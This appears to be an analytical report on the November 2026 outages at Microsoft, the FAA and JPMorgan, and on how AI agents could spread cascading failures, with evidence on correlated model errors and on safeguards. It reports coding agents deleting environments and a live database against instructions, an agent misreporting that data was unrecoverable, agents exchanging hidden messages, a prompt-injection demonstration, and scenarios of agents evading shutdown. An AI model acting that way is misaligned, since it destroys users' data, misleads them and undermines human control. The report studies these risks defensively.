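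| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Customers of the largest US bank, with delays at others | Software bug | Until that evening |
| United Airlines | 16 November | Fewer than 150 flights | Unspecified technology problem | 30 minutes |
| NSA | 17 November | Classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance | Not public |

Apple and the hotel company Marriott also had outages on 17 November. Apple blamed an internal update that it did not describe.

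Microsoft's outage has the best public explanation. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes an account by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. In July the company installed a fix on its gateway servers, which direct traffic to services such as email. The fix contained a defect that could freeze a server under certain loads. Microsoft introduced the fix gradually over several weeks, and it caused no trouble for more than three months. Load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer ones.

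About 15 hours before the outage, an automated system moved traffic from the chat service Teams onto the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, so each remaining server was carrying about 16 percent more than usual before the Teams traffic arrived. When American demand reached its daily peak, servers began to freeze.

Microsoft's traffic system then redirected requests to servers that still worked, as it normally does. The extra load made those servers freeze too, and barriers that should have contained the failure did not work. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reported that more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. If four in five servers fail and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server receives five times its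 usual load.

Restarted servers froze again under the backlog of traffic, as happens in a metastable failure. Engineers had to remove servers in groups, restart them, install a fix, restart them again and let traffic back gradually. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft realised at 19:20 UTC, three hours after the outage began, that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. Most of the servers had therefore failed before anyone understood why.

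This is the clearest feedback loop among the November outages, and Microsoft said AI played no part in it. The traffic system was conventional automation following a sensible rule. Gradual installation, which should protect against hasty patches, did not help here either, because the conditions that triggered the defect arose only months later.

Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, but some other harm was harder to undo. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. It disrupted urgent cancer referrals, and some hospitals cancelled operations. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated total losses at about $7 billion.

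### The ground stop and its flight figures

The FAA's problems began the next afternoon, while an L3Harris contractor was replacing an old copper connection with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Routers began flooding the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable and disrupted radio and radar. The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m.

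Explanations of the cause changed over the next three weeks. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reported that HPE, the router manufacturer's parent company, insisted its routers "did not fail". L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reported the preliminary findings that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. According to the analysis, a technician tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that the fibre line had a fault, and eventually forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

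So a person made a risky change under difficult conditions, but the change was not a security patch. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* explains that the copper line needed replacing because it was due to be discontinued. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also said the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, had played no role.

Published counts of affected flights differ widely. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations on 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines, but cautioned that the ground stop did not cause all of them. The Vanguard USA cites more than 9,000 cancellations that Friday and more than 5,000 on Saturday. TMZ's *Massive Nationwide Ground Stop Cause Revealed After Flight Chaos* (2026) gives 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, but calls the flights "disrupted", which may include delays. The Russian report attributes a count of more than 20,000 cancellations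 to the Wall Street Journal.

Much of the difference probably comes from counting different days and airlines. The FAA's total plus Saturday's cancellations already exceeds 17,000. The best available figure for the day is 12,462, although it is an upper limit on what the ground stop caused.

### JPMorgan Chase

On the morning of 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble viewing accounts, withdrawing money and making payments. Customers of other banks had delays when dealing with Chase, even though their own banks' systems were working. Chase blamed a software bug. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites an FBI official who traced the trouble to a software release from earlier that day. Transactions were posting normally again by the evening.

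The JPMorgan outage best fits the patching theory. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 22 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that security patches can cause glitches and that this had happened at JPMorgan. He compared the trouble to a sore arm after a vaccination. Bessent was in a position to know, but he was also trying to reassure the public. The bank had mentioned a bug but not a security patch. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, called the outage isolated and planned a detailed review.

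### Patching, a shared dependency or coincidence

Officials said that the outages were not cyberattacks and were unrelated to one another, but some also blamed a common pressure. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that many organisations were patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems. Senator Mark Warner blamed the speed at which AI finds flaws. If hurried patching broke several systems separately, the failures would be correlated even though none caused another.

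*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported that the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested instead that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing to the outages. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, disagreed. She said that cascading failures had been happening for decades and that these had nothing to do with AI-written code.

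T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in such a short time were "statistically improbable" as pure coincidence. He suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures, but could not rule it out.

Whether the week was improbable depends on what counts as a major outage. Walker reports that the monitoring service Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in a year, but recorded only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. If major outages occur independently at a rate of five every 30 days, a week with three or more happens about once every nine weeks, and a week with six or more about once in 15 years. The Los Angeles Times reached six by counting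 Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott and the NSA. Downdetector's count of three for the whole month must leave out some of these, so its typical rate can't be used to estimate how rare a week with all six would be.

Later findings have made rushed patching less plausible as a general explanation. Neither of the two largest outages fits it, since Microsoft had installed its faulty fix slowly and the FAA was replacing a line. It remains unclear from Microsoft's account whether a new update was involved in its outage. The company's president, Brad Smith, said the old software had interacted with "a new update" as well as a shift in traffic, according to Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026). Lamanna's three factors did not include a new update.

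### When a coding agent breaks something

Other outages are more directly connected to agents. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service had been down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

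Amazon publicly disputed this account. It blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader access than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their spending, and only in one region. Amazon then added safeguards, including review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

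Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. But the two accounts are largely compatible, because an agent can make a bad choice that it should never have had permission to carry out. People make such mistakes too. In January 2023, FAA contractors accidentally deleted files while repairing a database, which halted departures nationwide for about 90 minutes and led airlines to cancel more than 1,300 flights (Schaper, 2023, *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*).

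A case from July 2025 shows how an agent's mistake might mislead other agents. The software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and found that he could. Another agent that believed the claim might have started a new database and overwritten what was left. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

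In both cases one agent had too much access, and no other agent made the damage worse.

### Records that would settle the question

The November outages are good evidence of coupling, because a fault at one bank slowed payments at others and a gateway failure disrupted hospitals. The rise in newly found flaws is also good evidence that AI is putting pressure on software maintainers. Nobody has yet shown that one agent's change led another agent to make a harmful change.

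Investigators could test this with change records. Companies usually record who made each change to a live system, who approved it and which tests it passed. If they also recorded whether a person or an agent wrote the change, investigators could compare how often each kind fails. For security patches, investigators would also need to know when someone found the flaw and how long the testing took. If patches released within a day failed no more often than those tested for two weeks, the third link in the patching loop would be weak.

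Engineers often note which incident a change responds to. Investigators could use those notes to calculate how many new incidents, on average, result from the changes made to repair each one. This average would be the gain of the feedback loop in systems that are in use. Companies would need to share their records for investigators to measure it across companies, since a repair at one may break something at another. Investigators could also use those records to check whether the organisations whose systems failed in November had recently installed the same update.

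OpenAI and Anthropic both reported errors in the connectors that let their AI systems use Microsoft email and calendars. If agents kept retrying failed requests, they may have added to the waiting traffic that froze the restarted servers. Microsoft could use its logs to count those requests and compare them with the rest of the traffic.

The OCC can demand JPMorgan's records for its review, but US bank regulators normally keep such findings confidential.

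## What would make a cascade large or irreversible, and what stops one

The size of a cascade and the permanence of its damage have different causes, so a safeguard against one may not help with the other. Microsoft's November outage was very large but mostly reversible, while the much smaller July attack on Hugging Face did permanent damage.

### Reach, shared infrastructure and coupling

A cascade becomes large if it can reach many systems and spreads faster than people can work out what is happening. A small firm's mail server can freeze as quickly as Microsoft's gateway did, but few people depend on it.

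Many agents depend on the same few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments and three cloud companies provide roughly 60 percent of the computing that agents run on. A fault at one of them could stop or mislead a large share of agents on the same day.

Most developers keep a rival company's model ready as a backup, which makes a total stoppage less likely. But switching to a backup adds load to the companies still running. If the three model companies had equal shares of that 80 percent and one failed, sending all its customers to the other two would raise their traffic by half. Microsoft's outage spread in the same way. Agents are also starting to decide when to move load. Reid and colleagues mention a trial at the Australian phone company Telstra in which agents detect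 an outage and move network applications to healthy hardware.

A failure spreads from one sector to another when the second cannot work for long without what the first supplies. For example, a fault in an email gateway led some British hospitals to cancel operations. Agents could make failures spread faster. A clerk who notices a late delivery may wait until the afternoon to order elsewhere, whereas an agent can order at once.

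The size of a cascade also depends on how many other agents one agent can trigger, which varies with its position. Reid and colleagues describe Barrak's test of a team in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Deliberate attacks could spread further, because an attacker can instruct each agent to pass the malicious instructions on. According to Trout and colleagues, such attacks have occurred only in research demonstrations, and none has persisted or caused a major loss.

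### How often different models make the same mistake

Using several companies' models would limit a cascade if their errors were independent. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that they are not, but the amount of overlap depends heavily on the test.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some agreement above the random rate would be expected even among people, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

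*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how much pairs of models share wrong answers. It accounts for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models chose them. A score of 0 means the pair shares no more wrong answers than chance would produce, and 1 means that whenever either model is wrong, both give the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086.

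Tieman and Markou measured similarity by asking models unrelated, open-ended questions and using a compression program to see how many patterns two models' answers shared beyond the frequency of characters. Similarity in meaning did not predict shared errors, which were almost the same for the pairs closest in meaning (0.141) and those furthest apart (0.139). A company could use the compression test to choose models that fail together less often, but Tieman and Markou have not tested whether this makes a group of agents more reliable.

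Buying models from another supplier may do little by itself to avoid shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. At 0.42, the judges' errors cancel out no better than those of about 2.4 independent judges, however many are used.

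Forecasts overlapped even more in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, making the three models together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The choice of questions affects the correlation, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

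By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a cluster of other models. Claude and Gemini were also the two best performers, which appears to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues that more accurate models share more errors. Both findings may be correct, because *Response drift* measured the size of the errors on each task, while Kim and colleagues measured whether models chose the same wrong answer.

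A model's confidence may not reveal a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several versions of Claude were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The comparison covered only 46 questions, including six that all four models got wrong.

Wrong answers in a test are far from harmful actions, but a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews, but with the models about 20 percent got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions may add little to a single one.

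### What makes harm irreversible

An agent that can delete files, pay strangers, publish documents or control equipment can cause permanent damage before anyone reviews what it did, while one that can only read and recommend leaves the irreversible steps to someone else. Some of these actions are easy to make reversible. For example, a storage system can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a bank can hold a payment overnight.

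Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring agents while they run cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster, assuming nothing can intercept a harmful action once an agent starts it. That assumption may hold for a valve that opens in a fraction of a second, but not for a payment that takes a day to clear. The theorem is therefore most useful as a reason to sort actions by whether they can be delayed. For those that cannot, Nagaraj and Lee favour removing agents' ability to take them, because removal still works when agents become more capable, whereas monitoring has to keep improving.

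If a cascade deletes a company's data but cannot reach the backups, the company can restore the data, and the damage is a temporary outage. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya wiped computers throughout the shipping company Maersk and destroyed all but one copy of the directory its network needed to restart. The remaining copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there. If a company's agents can change both the live system and the backups, a cascade could delete both, and recovery would depend on similar luck.

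Stocks similarly give people time to respond. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a factory in North Carolina that made about 60 percent of the intravenous fluids used in American hospitals. Hospitals rationed their supplies and postponed operations while imports arrived. Rationing depends on people who know which patients can wait, and it fails if the stock runs out before replacements arrive.

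Finally, people may be able to do the work by hand. Most organisations that use agents today still employ staff who did the same job a year or two ago. This protection will weaken as those people leave, and an organisation may not notice that it has gone until the agents stop. Doing a tenth of the work by hand every month would show how many people the organisation would need to do all of it that way.

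### A false shortage at a hundred hospitals

The following example is hypothetical, and every number in it is invented.

A hundred hospitals each use 100 vials a day of a drug that some intensive-care patients need to survive. Each hospital has enough in stock for five days. One wholesaler supplies them all. It receives 10,000 vials a day, exactly what the hospitals use, and keeps 50,000 in reserve.

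At dawn a false report circulates that the factory has closed. Every agent that accepts the report immediately orders 20 days' supply, or 2,000 vials. The factory denies the report by noon, but by then the wholesaler's software has accepted the orders, and no agent withdraws its order. The software fills the earliest orders first and divides each day's supply evenly among those that arrived together. People need eight days to discover why other deliveries have stopped, cancel the large orders and move vials between hospitals. One in every 200 missed doses is fatal.

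If the hospitals use varied models and only ten agents accept the report, those ten take 20,000 vials from the reserve. Everyone else's deliveries continue, and the main cost is storage.

Now suppose that 80 agents run on one model and all accept the report. They order 160,000 vials, which would use up the reserve and the next 11 days' deliveries. The other 20 hospitals run out after five days. They miss 6,000 doses in the three days before people restore their supplies, and 30 patients die.

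A feedback loop can cause similar harm without a shared model. Suppose again that only ten agents accept the report, but 50 others, running on various models, treat a reserve below 35,000 vials as confirmation of a shortage. The first ten orders reduce the reserve to 30,000, so the other 50 agents order too, five for each of the original ten. The remaining 40 hospitals get no deliveries for seven days, and 40 patients die.

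The table starts from the case with 80 agents on one model and changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Days without deliveries at the other hospitals | Missed doses | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 6,000 | 30 |
| Agents may order at most 10 days' supply | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospitals hold 8 days' stock | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospitals hold 2 days' stock | 8 | 12,000 | 60 |
| Only 60 agents share the model | 7 | 8,000 | 40 |
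| Only 40 agents share the model | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pharmacists refuse half of the large orders | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An order limit of 12.5 days' supply or less prevents deaths here. The limit has to apply to a period, such as ten days' supply in any ten days, because an agent with a limit on each order could order twice.

Using more varied models does not steadily reduce deaths. Moving 20 of the 80 hospitals to a model that rejects the report raises deaths from 30 to 40, because the large orders still exhaust the supply and more hospitals are now at the back of the queue. Deaths stop only when 50 or fewer agents accept the report.

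Human sign-off works if at least 30 of the 80 pharmacists refuse. A pharmacist reviewing the order at dawn has only the report and her own shelves to go on, so she might reasonably approve it. If she reviews it after noon, she also has the factory's denial. Holding every unusually large order for six hours and then checking the news again would therefore have much the same effect without a pharmacist.

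Real hospitals would probably phone one another well before the eighth day, and doctors would look for substitute drugs. Even without these steps, the example ends with dozens of deaths rather than thousands.

### Which brakes have worked on agents

Limits on orders and spending have the best experimental support. Fixed limits worked in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, and limits on orders reduced the swings in the Beer Game. A limit well above normal use does little harm on an ordinary day, but it may block a hospital that really needs 20 days' supply.

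Trout and colleagues point out that existing limits on how often agents may call a service mainly help individual organisations manage their load. These limits were not designed to contain harmful behaviour across a large network. Voluntary limits are also weak because a firm that restrains its agents may lose scarce supplies to firms that do not. Reid and colleagues cite simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared fishery or pasture, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues conclude that whoever runs a shared market has to enforce the limits.

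A circuit breaker can respond to what all the agents do together, which limits on individual agents miss. Exchanges have long used them, but the evidence on language-model agents comes from simulations such as Wang and Saxena's. Reid and colleagues propose a graduated version that first slows agents and then pauses them when too many act in unison. The main drawback is that a false alarm stops legitimate business, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the right thresholds are hard to set.

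Varied models cost money to buy and test, and may also reduce accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models decided 93.3 percent of cases correctly by majority vote. A more varied panel that included open models, which anyone can download, decided 91.5 percent correctly. Models from different companies can also be more alike than they seem. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models.

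Separation failed in July, when OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker's bot. Separation is still valuable, because Hugging Face successfully locked out the remaining agents. However, separated agents cannot warn or help one another.

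Human approval is popular but has had less testing against cascades than people might assume. It stops an agent when the owner says no, but owners may approve many harmful actions that look sensible individually. It also takes staff time, and approving hundreds of requests a day can become a habit. A cooling-off period takes less staff time. Reid and colleagues suggest delaying transactions or letting owners cancel them for a limited time, so that people can still intervene without having to decide on every order.

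Who could impose these brakes depends on the governance tier.

| Brake | Singular: one organisation runs all the agents | Federated: organisations share rules | Open: no common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | The organisation | The marketplace operator | Each service, for its own users only |
| Rate and spending limits | The organisation | The operator or a payment company | Each owner, bank or tool provider |
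| Varied models | The organisation | Members, if their agreement requires it | Each owner, without knowing what others use |
| Separation | The organisation | The operator, within the marketplace | Each owner, for its own agents |
| Human approval or delay | The organisation | The operator, for large deals | Each owner, or a seller that insists on it |

In open environments, nobody can halt agents across all platforms. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought operators together to arrange a general halt, and that an operator who triggered one might be liable for the interruption. Revoking an agent's credentials is also difficult, because no central provider can tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Short-lived credentials would expire on their own, but they work poorly for long-running agents.

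Organisations also have weak incentives to prevent cascades. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, when one organisation's agents can infect another's, each organisation spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. For example, a hospital that limits its agent's orders mainly protects patients elsewhere, whereas buying three extra days' stock at least protects its own patients.

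### When a brake spreads the trouble

Stopping many agents at once may cause more harm than the original fault. If a regulator in the hospital example halted all 100 purchasing agents and nobody could order by hand, every hospital would run out after five days. Patients would then miss 10,000 doses a day, and 50 of them would die each day. A six-hour halt would be harmless. If staff could order 60 percent of the usual amount by phone, stocks would last 12.5 days instead of five. A halt that blocked only unusually large orders would avoid the problem.

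The prospect of a halt can also change behaviour. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock market after a 7 percent fall. Regulators suspended the breaker after it closed the market on two of its first four trading days. Many observers believed traders had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Reid and colleagues would keep the triggers secret so that agents could not exploit them. But a hospital that doesn't know when its purchasing agent might stop has more reason to order early.

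Agents may also stop halfway through a job. For example, an agent might cancel an old supply contract and stop before signing the new one, leaving its owner with no contract. Restarting thousands of agents at once could then overload the services they use, because they would all have delayed work to finish. Engineers can reduce this risk by restarting agents in groups, as Microsoft did with its gateway servers.

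Insurers have acted as a brake before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the terrorism insurance market collapsed, which stopped major construction projects and grounded commercial flights until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers, investors and customers all withdrew from AI at once.

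### What insurers' caution reveals

Insurers are a useful check on predictions of disaster because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Trout and colleagues, who include people from several insurers, wrote in July 2026 that strange behaviour among groups of agents had neither lasted long nor caused catastrophic losses. In insurance, "catastrophic" usually means losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so smaller losses may well have occurred.

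The record is also short and incomplete. The paper appeared in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. It reports that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned the risk nor included it in the price, so many insurers didn't know how much they could lose. They may pay a claim without recognising that interacting agents caused it.

Some insurance policies that address the risk exclude certain losses, such as those from a widespread failure at a model company, and others cap payments at tens of millions of dollars. These terms show that insurers do not want to bear a very large loss that hits many customers at once. We can't infer from them how likely such a loss is, because insurers also cap payments when they have too little data to set a price.

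The lead author works for a company that insures AI and gains if businesses consider the risk serious but manageable. The paper estimates that no more than fifty people worldwide study failures among groups of agents full-time, so a lack of known disasters is less reassuring than it would be in aviation, where investigators examine every serious accident.

### From an outage to mass death or lasting loss of control

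Ordinary software failures have already cost billions of dollars and disrupted urgent medical care. The claim that agents reacting to one another could cause a failure of that size is still an extrapolation from theory, simulations and smaller incidents. There is no well-documented case of such a cascade killing anyone.

A cascade would kill thousands of people only if several protections failed together. In the hospital example, many drugs would have to run short in many regions, without substitutes, and weeks would have to pass before people could take over. Disruptions to power, transport and communications could make this more likely by hindering repairs. But the claim that one failing sector could lead to several that prevent one another's recovery is based on scenarios, not on anything agents have done.

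Lasting loss of control would require agents to keep operating after people had tried to stop them. Reid and colleagues describe how agents could do this by copying themselves, obtaining computing power and evading shutdown. The July attack is weak evidence for this scenario, because OpenAI erased the agents' first message board without knowing what it was, and Hugging Face's lockout worked. The incident shows that agents can act unnoticed for days, but not that they can survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

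People could also lose control without any resistance from the agents. If hospitals could no longer order supplies by hand, officials might leave faulty purchasing agents running because a halt would kill more patients than the fault. No known group of agents is yet that hard to switch off. Regular drills in working without agents would show whether a group was becoming so.
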